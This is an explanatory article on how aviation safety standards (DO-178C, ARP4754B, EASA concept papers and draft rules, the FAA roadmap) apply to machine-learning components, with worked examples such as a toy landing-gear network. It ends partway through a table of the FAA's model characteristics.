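# Machine learning in aviation: what safety guidance asks for and what the evidence can show

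## How aviation systems are approved, and why trained models do not fit

In machine learning, a training procedure sets a program's behaviour from examples, instead of a programmer writing it out. Aircraft makers want it for tasks that are hard to program directly, such as finding a runway in a camera image or turning radio speech into text. Before such a function may fly on a commercial aircraft, its developer has to show an aviation authority that it is safe. The accepted ways of showing this were developed for software that people specify and write by hand. They were not designed for a *learned component*, meaning a part of an aviation system whose behaviour comes from training on data.

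The two main authorities here are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft and their equipment in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which does so in the European Union. Both write broad requirements and leave much of the detailed method to industry committees. SAE International and RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish the standards these committees produce. EUROCAE gives the shared documents its own numbers, so the software standard DO-178C is also ED-12C. These standards have no legal force by themselves, but the authorities recognise them as a "means of compliance", a method they accept for showing that a requirement is met (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*). A developer may propose another method, but must then persuade the authority that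 it is good enough.

### From a hazard to an assurance level

For large aeroplanes, the central requirement is numbered 25.1309 in both the American and European rules. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, describes one accepted way to meet it. The work starts early in the design with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft and its systems stopped or malfunctioned. A *failure condition* is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that is caused by failures or errors. The engineers put each failure condition in one of five classes of severity.

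In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) carried out such an assessment for a research system that uses neural networks to identify the lamp or other device connected to an aircraft computer. Mistaking one lamp colour for another has no effect on safety. Classifying a healthy lamp as broken leads to early maintenance, which is minor. Classifying a broken lamp as healthy means a light stays dark while the system treats it as lit, which is major. Mistaking some other device for a lamp and sending current into it may cause a fire, which is catastrophic. All four errors are wrong labels, so an overall accuracy figure for the network would lump them together, and it cannot be used for approval until someone has sorted the errors by their effect on the aircraft.

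Severity then fixes two things, the highest probability that the rules allow for the failure condition and the rigour with which developers must work.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
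| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work for the crew | 10⁻³ (for reference; no calculation required) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The numerical limits on failure probability are less scientific than they look. According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), about a tenth of serious accidents came from failures of aircraft systems, and it seemed reasonable to limit such accidents in new designs to one in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody could check that total until every system on the aircraft had been analysed, so the rule-makers assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by a hundred gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition. The FAA first attached numbers to its probability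 terms in 1982 and still treats them as an aid to engineering judgement. The calculated probability of a hazardous or catastrophic condition can be up to three times the limit and still pass as "on the order of" it. But no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

The last column of the table holds the design assurance level, or DAL, a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check a system or one of its parts. Several standards explain what each grade demands. SAE's ARP4754B governs the development of the aircraft and its systems, which covers requirements, architecture, redundancy, monitors and the assignment of DALs. Its companion, ARP4761A, covers the safety assessment used in that development. Once engineers have divided a system into parts, DO-178C governs the software and DO-254 the complex electronic hardware, such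 as custom chips.

### Why software has a level and no failure rate

The probability limits do not apply to software by itself. Engineers can measure how often a pump or a chip breaks and use that rate in the safety calculation. Software does not wear out. An error in it is present from delivery and does harm whenever the inputs reach it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes a sentence from DO-178C to the effect that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error in the way that engineers do for random hardware failures. Summaries of the standard tend to obscure this. The tool vendor Rapita Systems, for instance, prints a failure rate beside each software level, with 10⁻⁹ next to level A, but that rate applies to the failure condition on the aircraft, and the software itself is assigned only the level.

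The letter indicates how much disciplined work developers must do. According to the FAA, exhaustive testing can still catch the errors in a simple device, but a system with complex functions has more internal states than anyone can list, let alone test, and confirming a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take far more test hours than any programme can fly. Developers of such systems instead use *development assurance*, a planned and documented process meant to give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. DO-178C divides the process into objectives, and by Rapita's count 71 apply at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C.

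According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), investigators have never attributed the crash of a commercial aircraft to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. That record is impressive, but it excludes cases in which software correctly implemented a flawed requirement. It is less clear why the process works. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers a theory that each group of objectives a developer completes adds to the confidence that the software has no faults, and fault-free software never fails, however long it flies. To quantify the theory, the paper suggests asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a flawed requirement. So even for conventional software, the step from a completed process to a safe product rests largely on experience with products of that kind, and that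 experience does not carry over to trained networks, which are a different kind of product.

Two activities in DO-178C matter most for what follows. *Traceability* means that developers keep two-way links between requirements, code and tests, so that every requirement can be traced to the code that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement that justifies it. *Structural coverage analysis* takes place after engineers run tests written from the requirements, and identifies any code the tests did not reach. Unreached code may mean that a requirement is missing, that the tests are weak, or that the code does something nobody intended. One purpose of the analysis is to help show that the code has no unintended functions, according to an official answer to a frequently asked question about the standard, reproduced in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning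 Enabled Systems* (2020).

### Ordinary code beside a small network

A made-up landing-gear warning shows both activities at work:

```
# Requirement 12: warn if the aircraft is below 500 ft with the gear up
if height_ft < 500 and not gear_down:
    warning = True
else:
    warning = False
```

Every line traces back to requirement 12. The strictest coverage measure in DO-178C is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that each condition in a decision must be true in at least one test and false in another, and must change the outcome independently of the others. Three tests achieve that here. At 400 feet with the gear up, the warning sounds. At 600 feet with the gear up, it stays silent, which shows that height alone can change the result. At 400 feet with the gear down, it also stays silent, which shows the same for the gear. If the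 programmer had left in an extra branch that mutes the warning above 200 knots, and all three tests used lower speeds, the coverage report would show that the branch never ran, and someone would have to justify it or delete it.

Suppose next that a developer trains a tiny neural network on examples of the same rule and obtains this:

```
h = height_ft / 1000            # gear = 1 when down, 0 when up
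a = tanh( 1.7*h + 0.9*gear - 0.6)
b = tanh(-0.8*h - 1.1*gear + 0.7)
warning = (-1.3*a + 0.9*b + 0.05) > 0
```

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The two lines that use it are the network's *neurons*, and the nine constants set by training are its *weights* (the constants that stand alone are also called biases). The network passes all three tests, but the number 500 appears nowhere in it. Seven of the nine weights together produce the height limit, so no reviewer could trace any one of them to a requirement. The limit is also slightly off. The network switches at about 498 feet, so at 499 feet with the gear up it gives no warning, which breaches requirement 12. Coverage analysis would not reveal this error, because one test runs every line and both neurons, and the first two tests together produce both outcomes of the only decision. A careful tester would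 still catch it by trying 499 feet, because the requirement gives the boundary, but nobody can write down the boundaries for a network that reads camera images.

Large networks behave the same way. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100 percent code coverage. The industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. But when the experimenters cited by Dmitriev et al. counted only the neurons that an input activated, the share fell below 10 percent, so a more demanding measure seems possible.

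Researchers have tried to develop coverage measures for neural networks, but the results offer certifiers little reassurance. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues that MC/DC, when applied to neural networks, is either trivial or intractable, depending on the type of neuron. A tanh neuron contains no branch, so there is nothing to cover. The common alternative, the ReLU, passes positive sums on and turns negative ones into zero, so each neuron acts as a branch, and a useful network has far too many to test one by one. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) adds an objection to measures designed for neurons. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong) appeared throughout the space that such measures divide up, while natural inputs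 were very sparse there. A high score might therefore come more from searching for contrived inputs than from testing those the aircraft will meet.

### Requirements that sit in the data

Traceability and coverage both assume a full set of written requirements, but some tasks cannot be fully specified in writing. Vidot and colleagues give the example of runway detection. No text or engineering model can list every way a runway may look in all weather and lighting and through every camera, so developers collect perhaps millions of images and rely on them to complete the description. The images then become part of the specification. The developers have to describe the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work, and show that the images represent it correctly and sufficiently. This requires a description of the task that is independent of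 the images, because otherwise there would be nothing to check them against.

The missing links also allow unintended behaviour. Mislabelled images or an unbalanced dataset can teach a network something false without causing any visible error in the code. In a conventional program, a coverage report might expose an unintended function. But Cofer, an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, says in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that coverage of a network cannot detect unintended behaviour, or gaps in the requirements or the data.

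Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating a network's weights as configuration and rejected the idea. Avionics software already loads tables and databases, which DO-178C calls parameter data items, and nobody traces each entry in a navigation database to a line of design. However, the standard requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the contents of such a file. This is practical for a small, simple table, but they judge it impossible for a large network whose weights no human can interpret.

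Dmitriev and colleagues' own proposal works only at level D. Developers would train the network as part of system design and hand it to the software team as a finished set of low-level requirements, meaning requirements detailed enough to write code from directly. At level D, the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply and structural coverage is not needed, which removes the two worst obstacles. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every remaining objective by ordinary means. Their reading of the standards is sound, but it adds no evidence about networks. Level D treats software as a black box that has to pass tests against its stated requirements and, as Cofer points out, includes nothing aimed at unintended function. Both obstacles still apply from level C upwards, and also under DO-254 when engineers build the network into a custom chip.

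All of this assumes that the network does not change after training. The FAA distinguishes *learned* systems, whose weights developers freeze before delivery, from *learning* systems, which keep adjusting in service. With a frozen network, engineers test and the authority approves the same version that flies. A network that keeps learning may change after its first flight, so the evidence used to approve it may no longer apply. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA's first approvals will be for frozen models, and EASA's early guidance also concentrates on training before deployment. The cases in the following sections concern frozen models unless stated otherwise.

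### The Statement of Concerns

In 2021 a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE published the industry's view of the mismatch. SAE issued the document on 30 April as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE announced its edition, *ER-022* (2021), five days later. Both are usually known by the subtitle, *Statement of Concerns*. In this gap analysis, the committee reviewed the existing standards for aerospace systems, software and hardware to establish how and why developers cannot rely on them for machine learning. The trade publication AIN (2021) reported that the document also contains a survey of techniques, proposed use cases in the air and on the ground, and a staged plan for a new standard.

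Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee found existing aeronautical standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and concluded that industry will have to develop new means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the finding more narrowly, saying that traditional development assurance does not give enough confidence *on its own*. On that reading, the old standards stay in force and the question is what to add to them. Most of the concerns they list from the document fit this reading, including specifications made of data, gaps in training sets, unintended behaviour that usual checks miss, and outputs that neither designers nor users can explain. Another concern arises outside the network, because its performance is measured statistically and engineers have to fit that uncertainty into a system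 whose other parts they treat as deterministic.

Vidot and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, expected no change to the regulation itself as long as training happens before deployment. They thought the industry lacked guidance on how to show compliance. Five years later, that guidance is still missing for the more critical functions. Data-driven development conflicts with the process prescribed by DO-178C and ARP4754A (the predecessor of ARP4754B), which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026) describes as a recurring challenge across aviation uses of AI. The paper also cites a review of certification methods, which found that mathematical proof, monitoring in operation and limits built into the system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives, and that no method is sufficient at every level of criticality.

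## The European guidance and draft rules for machine learning

EASA set out to write general guidance for learned components before it approved the first products, while the FAA preferred to work from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues trace the European effort to a first AI roadmap in 2020. Roadmap 2.0 followed in May 2023, and EASA has also issued a special condition, a series of concept papers and a draft rule. Of these, only the special condition can bind an applicant today.

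### From a concept paper to a draft rule

Ahead of any regulation, an EASA concept paper sets out the objectives that the agency expects applicants to meet. Issue 01, published on 20 December 2021, covered machine learning that assists a human. Its objectives gained legal force four months later through a *special condition*, which is an extra requirement that an authority sets when existing rules do not cover a novel feature. EASA issued the condition, SC-AI-01, on 19 April 2022 after an applicant proposed to embed a deep neural network in a system. In the three-page document, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), EASA asks the applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in Chapter C of Issue 01 and to plan the development accordingly.

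The condition, SC-AI-01, supplements CS-23, the European code for small aeroplanes, because EASA says the code has no adequate provisions on explainability or ethics. EASA does not say the same about safety, presumably because the general requirement that systems be safe covers neural networks as well as any other system. But applicants have no accepted way of showing that a network meets that requirement, and SC-AI-01 does not provide one. EASA ticked "No" on the form for associated means of compliance. The applicant therefore has to meet every applicable objective and persuade EASA, for each one, that the evidence is good enough.

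Issue 02 followed in March 2024, with 283 pages, and adds systems in which a human and an AI work as a team. EASA calls the paper's objectives "usable" but says they are not yet definitive or detailed guidance and that following them does not guarantee approval. The paper also lists "anticipated" means of compliance, which EASA expects to complete using research, discussions within certification projects and industry standards. In the meantime, EASA can apply the material to a project through a Certification Review Item, the European counterpart of the FAA's issue paper. SC-AI-01 still refers to Issue 01, so Issue 02 does not automatically bind an applicant under that condition.

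EASA published the draft rule on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first product of rulemaking task RMT.0742. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). NPA 2025-07 turns the more settled part of the guidance into proposed specifications. Issue 03 is a separate document that explores topics beyond that part, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge) and systems that operate without a human present.

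### What the AI Act requires of aviation

The draft rule exists partly because of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's framework law on aviation safety. Under the amendment, future aviation rules on AI used as a safety component must take the requirements into account. EASA has to turn them into something an aircraft designer can use. Its page for the draft says that the new specifications should support AI in the aviation domains named in Article 108 and allow other domains to adopt the same framework later.

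Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show some of this translation. They relate the concept paper's ethics objectives to four articles of the Act, on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The objectives cover matters such as personal privacy, unfair bias and the risk that people lose skills once a machine does the work. The slides move over-reliance on the system from ethics to human factors, where engineers already have methods for studying it.

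On 29 June 2026, the Council gave final approval to a package of simplifications to the Act, described in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Where a sector's own law has similar AI requirements, the EU can now limit how the Act applies to avoid duplication. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the European Commission may add AI requirements through the machinery regulation.

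EUbusiness mentions medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft as sectors with possible overlaps, but not aviation. Aviation needed the relief less because Article 108 already applied the requirements through aviation law, much as the new arrangement does for machinery. EASA (2026) still presents Article 108 as the link between the two laws in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The changes therefore seem to alter little for aircraft makers, and the texts EASA writes under RMT.0742 are still the ones to follow.

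### Who decides, and how much harm an error can do

EASA classifies AI systems by how much the human hands over to them. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2, and Issue 03 adds Level 3. The finer divisions in this table follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
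| 1A | Sharpens what the user perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help reach the user's goal | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Acts automatically towards a shared goal, as a teammate | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Watches from a distance and steps in when alerted |
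| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

These AI levels describe who decides, and they are independent of the design assurance levels (DALs) in the previous section, which reflect the harm an error can do. A Level 1A system that draws a runway in the wrong place on a pilot's display might contribute to a serious accident even though the pilot makes every decision. EASA warns in its September paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it wants authorities to ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

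The objectives fall into four building blocks. *Trustworthiness analysis* comes first and applies in full to every system. The applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. *AI assurance* covers the data, the training and the evidence about the finished model. *Human factors* covers the people who use the system, and *safety risk mitigation* deals with the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain or verify the model. The depth of work required in the last three depends on the AI level and the criticality of the application.

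### The W-shaped process

Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down the left side from aircraft requirements to detailed design, and back up the right side through tests at each stage. EASA adds a second V for machine learning, which makes a W.

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain (ODD), for example daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility.
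2. They derive data requirements from that domain, then collect, label and check the images.
3. They train a model and test it on images kept apart from training.
4. They convert the trained model into software or hardware that can run on the aircraft, and check that it still behaves as it did on the training computers.
5. They integrate the component into the system and verify the whole against the requirements they started from.

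The fourth step can change how the model behaves. Training usually happens on powerful computers, while avionics have limited memory and processing power, so developers may store the weights with fewer digits or remove some of them. In the small landing-gear network of the previous section, rounding a weight would change the height at which the warning switches on. Objective LM-06, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, requires developers to document such transformations and show that they do not degrade the model's behaviour. ("LM" marks objectives on the learning process, and "DM" those on data management.) LM-03 requires developers to qualify the training environment if they want credit for the training software, but EASA would rather rely on evidence about the frozen model used in flight.

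In this process, the operational design domain (ODD) partly replaces the traceability that a neural network lacks, because a developer can at least show that an output occurred under conditions for which the system was designed and tested. This is weaker than traceability, because an output can be wrong even when conditions are well inside the ODD. The remaining objectives mostly concern making such errors unlikely.

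### Data quality and completeness

The requirements for data resemble those for any engineering material. Under DM-07 and DM-08, developers must define what they need from their datasets, including accuracy, correct labels and completeness, and verify that the data comply. They must also document the route from raw recordings to the delivered model, so that investigators can trace a fault back to the images or training run that caused it. Much of this work is laborious but familiar. Reviewers can check a sample of labels, and configuration control can tie each model to its dataset.

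Completeness is harder to show. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) interprets DM-08 and LM-16, an objective on the completeness of verification, as together requiring evidence that no safety gaps exist anywhere in the ODD. EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small cells, or hypercubes, and checking how much data each contains and how stable the model is there. With two parameters, such as distance and visibility, this is a table an engineer can fill in. With ten parameters cut into five bands each, it has 5¹⁰ cells, or about 9.8 million. A million images would leave nearly 90% of the cells empty, even if no two images shared a cell.

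Many of those cells will be impossible or irrelevant, such as bright sunlight at midnight, and engineers can argue for leaving them out. But the count still depends on which parameters they thought of, and a full table gives no evidence about a condition missing from the list, such as an unusual reflection on a wet runway. The paper calls the evidence of completeness "a significant engineering hurdle", and the MLEAP research project, which EASA managed, worked on methods for this problem. The guidance's goal is reasonable, but the technique it suggests works only when the domain is small.

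### Generalisation and LM-04

A trained model has to work on inputs that its developers did not use to build it. To meet LM-02 and LM-05, developers follow the usual practice of choosing performance measures and testing the model on independent data from realistic conditions. To meet LM-04, they also need to provide *quantifiable generalisation bounds*, which are mathematical limits, under stated assumptions, on how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data.

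A developer can calculate a limit on a model's error rate at two points, and EASA's guidance uses both. The first is before training, when statistical theory gives a limit that depends on how flexible the chosen type of model is and how many examples the developer has. EASA concedes that these limits are loose for large networks. In bad cases the limit is above 100 percent, which is useless because no model's error rate can exceed 100 percent.

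After training, the developer can check the expected performance on a separate test set, and the resulting bound no longer depends on the size of the network. For example, if a model makes no errors on 3,000 independent test images, its error rate is below about one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence. This bound is often usable, but it assumes that the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet. If all 3,000 came from dry runways, the figure does not apply to wet ones. The check after training therefore avoids the weakness of the theory but depends on representative data, and the methods for ensuring that data are representative are incomplete.

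Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. This is sensible, but it leaves open how to combine the results into a number that a safety assessment can use, and what to do when theory gives a limit of 90 percent and testing gives one of 0.1 percent. EASA looked to research for an answer. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final MLEAP report, the project was to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance, with generalisation as one of three main subjects. The objective was therefore set before the method for meeting it, and applicants under SC-AI-01 have had to work in that order since 2022.

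### Stability and robustness

A model is *stable* if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. It is *robust* if it keeps working acceptably in adverse or unusual conditions. For example, a runway detector is unstable if its output changes sharply when slight noise alters a few pixels. A detector may be stable and still not robust if it fails whenever the sun shines into the lens.

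EASA expects evidence of both across the whole ODD, including rare conditions and combinations of conditions near its edges. Developers can add noise to test images, simulate fog or glare, and search for inputs that cause errors. These tests are good at finding faults but cannot show that none remain, because a camera can produce far more images than anyone can test. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concludes that statistical testing alone does not satisfy the objectives.

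The alternative is to prove mathematically that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a given region. Researchers have done this for small networks with a handful of numerical inputs. EASA also asks for verification against requirements, and a proof needs those requirements to be stated precisely first, which is difficult for images. An engineer can require that brightening every pixel by 2 percent must not move the detected runway by more than one metre, but no such precise requirement exists for runway detection as a whole, as the previous section explained. Proof can therefore cover stability around chosen images, but the claim that the detector works throughout its domain still rests on tests.

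### Explainability

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need different information than a pilot does, so Issue 02 puts *development explainability* under AI assurance and *operational explainability* under human factors.

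The most useful explanation for a pilot may be short. A landing aid could outline the detected runway on the camera picture, show how confident it is, and warn when conditions leave the ODD. The developer can test such a display in a simulator by measuring whether pilots notice wrong outputs and respond in time. Ordinary human factors work can therefore produce evidence for the objective, even though it sounds vague. The confidence figure is a difficulty because neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs, and a display that shows 98 percent next to a false runway is worse than one that shows nothing.

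Engineers can use techniques such as model types that are easier to interpret, methods that extract approximate rules from a network, and heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A heatmap can expose a gross mistake, such as a detector responding to the approach lights instead of the runway. But a heatmap that highlights the runway does not prove that the network will respond to the next runway for the same reason. EASA accepts that full insight may not be possible. In that case, it expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk, so part of the safety argument depends on the system around the model.

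### Monitoring in service and retraining

Approval depends on a description of operating conditions, but those conditions change. Airports repaint their markings, cameras age, and operators open routes to places that look unlike anything in the training data. Engineers call this *drift*. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, as when an airline starts flying to snow-covered airports, from concept drift, where the right answer for a given input changes.

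EASA asks applicants to record data from AI-based systems for monitoring in use, for the applicant's continuous safety assessment, and for investigating accidents and incidents. Its September paper also suggests that authorities ask how the applicant will detect declining performance, drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

Software on the aircraft can detect that images have become darker than those in the training set, but it usually cannot detect its own errors, because nobody supplies the correct answers during the flight. Someone has to retrieve the recordings, label a sample and compare the labels with the software's output. The applicant then has to decide how large a decline in performance should lead to a restriction or a withdrawal. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, which draws on a review of standards and interviews with experts, finds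 that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on newer data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only supervised learning done offline, so retraining has to happen on the ground, and it produces a different model from the one EASA approved. In the landing-gear example, adding ten training cases could change all nine weights and move the switching height from 498 feet to 503, or to 470. Engineers can often show that changing one module of ordinary software does not affect the others, but a neural network has no such separate modules. Retraining that improves its performance on snowy runways may cause new errors on dry ones.

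Most of the evidence about the old model's behaviour therefore needs renewing, although the requirements, the test set and much of the process can carry over. When the development environment or the computing platform changes, EASA's guidance requires an impact analysis to establish which objectives the applicant must meet again, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. A shorter route for routine retraining is still missing. It would need agreement in advance on the limits of what may change and on which tests would be enough. Issue 03 may help a little. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to gather data. A developer could run a retrained model alongside the approved one and compare their answers before switching over.

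### Why levels A and B are closed for now

EASA's most consequential limit is that it will initially accept only machine learning constituents that contain no items at DAL A or B, the two most demanding assurance levels. (A constituent is the model together with its input and output processing, and an item is a piece of hardware or software within it.) Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this limit to aviation's lack of much operating experience with machine learning and the absence of an accepted assurance technique for these levels. An applicant cannot avoid the limit by arguing that the model is only a small part of a larger system, because the learned part has to meet the full rigour of the level assigned to it.

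Given the objectives discussed above, this cautious limit also seems realistic. At level C, an authority might accept thorough testing, a well-justified dataset and a safeguard elsewhere in the system. At level A, it would need evidence of completeness and generalisation that developers cannot yet produce for a large network. EASA intends to revisit the limit as techniques improve.

Neither EASA's announcement of Issue 03 nor its September overview, which also covers the draft rule, mentions any relaxation. Level 3 in the new concept paper is not one, because an AI level does not measure how severe a failure would be. An automatic system that sorts maintenance photographs overnight could be Level 3 and have little effect on safety.

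*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes another proposal in Issue 03 that could matter more. It would lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant shows a *net safety benefit*. Safety assessments traditionally cover the effects of a system's failures but not the accidents it prevents. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. On that description, a function that now needs level B might need only level C, so it could use machine learning without any change to the exclusion. But the applicant would have to measure the benefit, which requires much the same evidence about performance in service that is hard to obtain before approval.

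### Approvals so far and the second draft

EASA expected to have approved an AI system by now. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reported that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, and wrote that several aircraft and equipment manufacturers had already applied. EASA confirms that it has used special conditions to apply the first two concept papers to certification projects.

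EASA's September 2026 paper lists its roadmap, concept papers, draft rule and research, but no approved system, airborne or ground-based. It describes AI as "already being explored" for assisting aircrew and air traffic controllers. The paper is an overview for other authorities, not a register of certificates, so the omission is only weak evidence that no approved system exists. Still, EASA would probably have mentioned a first approval, since it would have been the best available proof that the framework works.

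The rulemaking is also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. The draft is generic and covers systems at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal has to fit its requirements into the rules for each part of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the planned date for that proposal, which had not appeared when Ryan wrote. In its terms of reference, EASA lists for amendment regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, air traffic management, ground equipment, aerodromes and drone airspace, along with all the related certification specifications. Until those amendments are in force, a European applicant with a learned component will still work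 under a special condition and agree the evidence with EASA one project at a time.

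## A cruise-altitude adviser and a runway sign reader: approval at low criticality

The FAA has written much less guidance on machine learning than EASA. It has asked companies to bring it real projects, preferably ones in which an error would do little harm, and plans to base general policy on what it learns. Collins Aerospace brought one of the first, a neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center have tried to make a network that reads airport signs meet the existing standards, as an academic exercise without seeking approval from an authority.

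### The FAA's roadmap

In 2022 an advisory committee recommended that the FAA give industry a clear direction on AI. According to *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), the agency hired a chief scientific adviser on machine learning in June 2022 and began writing its roadmap in May 2023. It published the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap covers aircraft and related systems used in flight, and it excludes ethics except where an ethical problem is also a safety problem. For example, a system that monitors pilots' health has to work for pilots of every ethnicity.

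The most far-reaching of the roadmap's seven principles is to use existing requirements and methods unless they prove inadequate. The FAA expects its rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned components, because they require only that a system perform its intended function and create no unacceptable hazard. The problem is with the software and hardware standards, for the reasons given in the first section. The FAA therefore separates the trained model, which it regards as a mathematical function, from its implementation in software or a chip. Showing that the function is good enough requires new methods, but the FAA considers the implementation "entirely traditional".

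Under other principles, companies should start with functions of low criticality and with kinds of flying where society accepts more risk, such as experimental aircraft and small drones. The FAA calls this range of accepted risk the *safety continuum*. It says level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause loss of control of a small drone. Level D may therefore reflect that nobody is on board, rather than that a failure would have only a slight effect on the aircraft.

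### From single projects to policy

An *issue paper* is the document in which the FAA and an applicant agree on how the applicant will show that a novel feature complies with the rules. It suits a technology with no standard methods because the two sides can tailor the evidence to one product. But each applicant has to start a new negotiation, and the FAA concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps products off the market.

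The roadmap has a schedule for replacing these negotiations with policy. The FAA planned to draft both a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI early and a memo listing points to discuss by the end of 2024. Position papers, which would generalise from several issue papers about similar uses, were due in early 2026. Advisory circulars had no date. The FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years (2027 to 2029).

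None of these documents appears to have come out in final form by early December 2026. The FAA's newer announcements about AI mostly concern its own work. Gilbert (2025) reported in *FAA Sets Interim AI Policy for Agency Personnel* on limits to how staff and contractors use generative AI. In November, Daleo (2026) reported in *Bedford* that the FAA's administrator was looking at AI for spaceflight data, weather prediction and certification projects. Neither affects what an applicant has to show about a network on an aircraft. The FAA has continued its technical meetings with industry, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) comes from one held in August 2025.

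### Six measurable characteristics

At these meetings the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably do its job. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the definitions. The made-up examples below concern a network that recommends a cruise altitude from the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the wind. Its developers trained it on outputs from an older algorithm.

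| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | The algorithm gives 36,000 ft for one case in the data and the network gives 35,900 ft |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The domain covers weights of 50 to 80 tonnes, but the network also returns an altitude for 95 tonnes |
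| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | On new cases the network is off by 120 ft on average |
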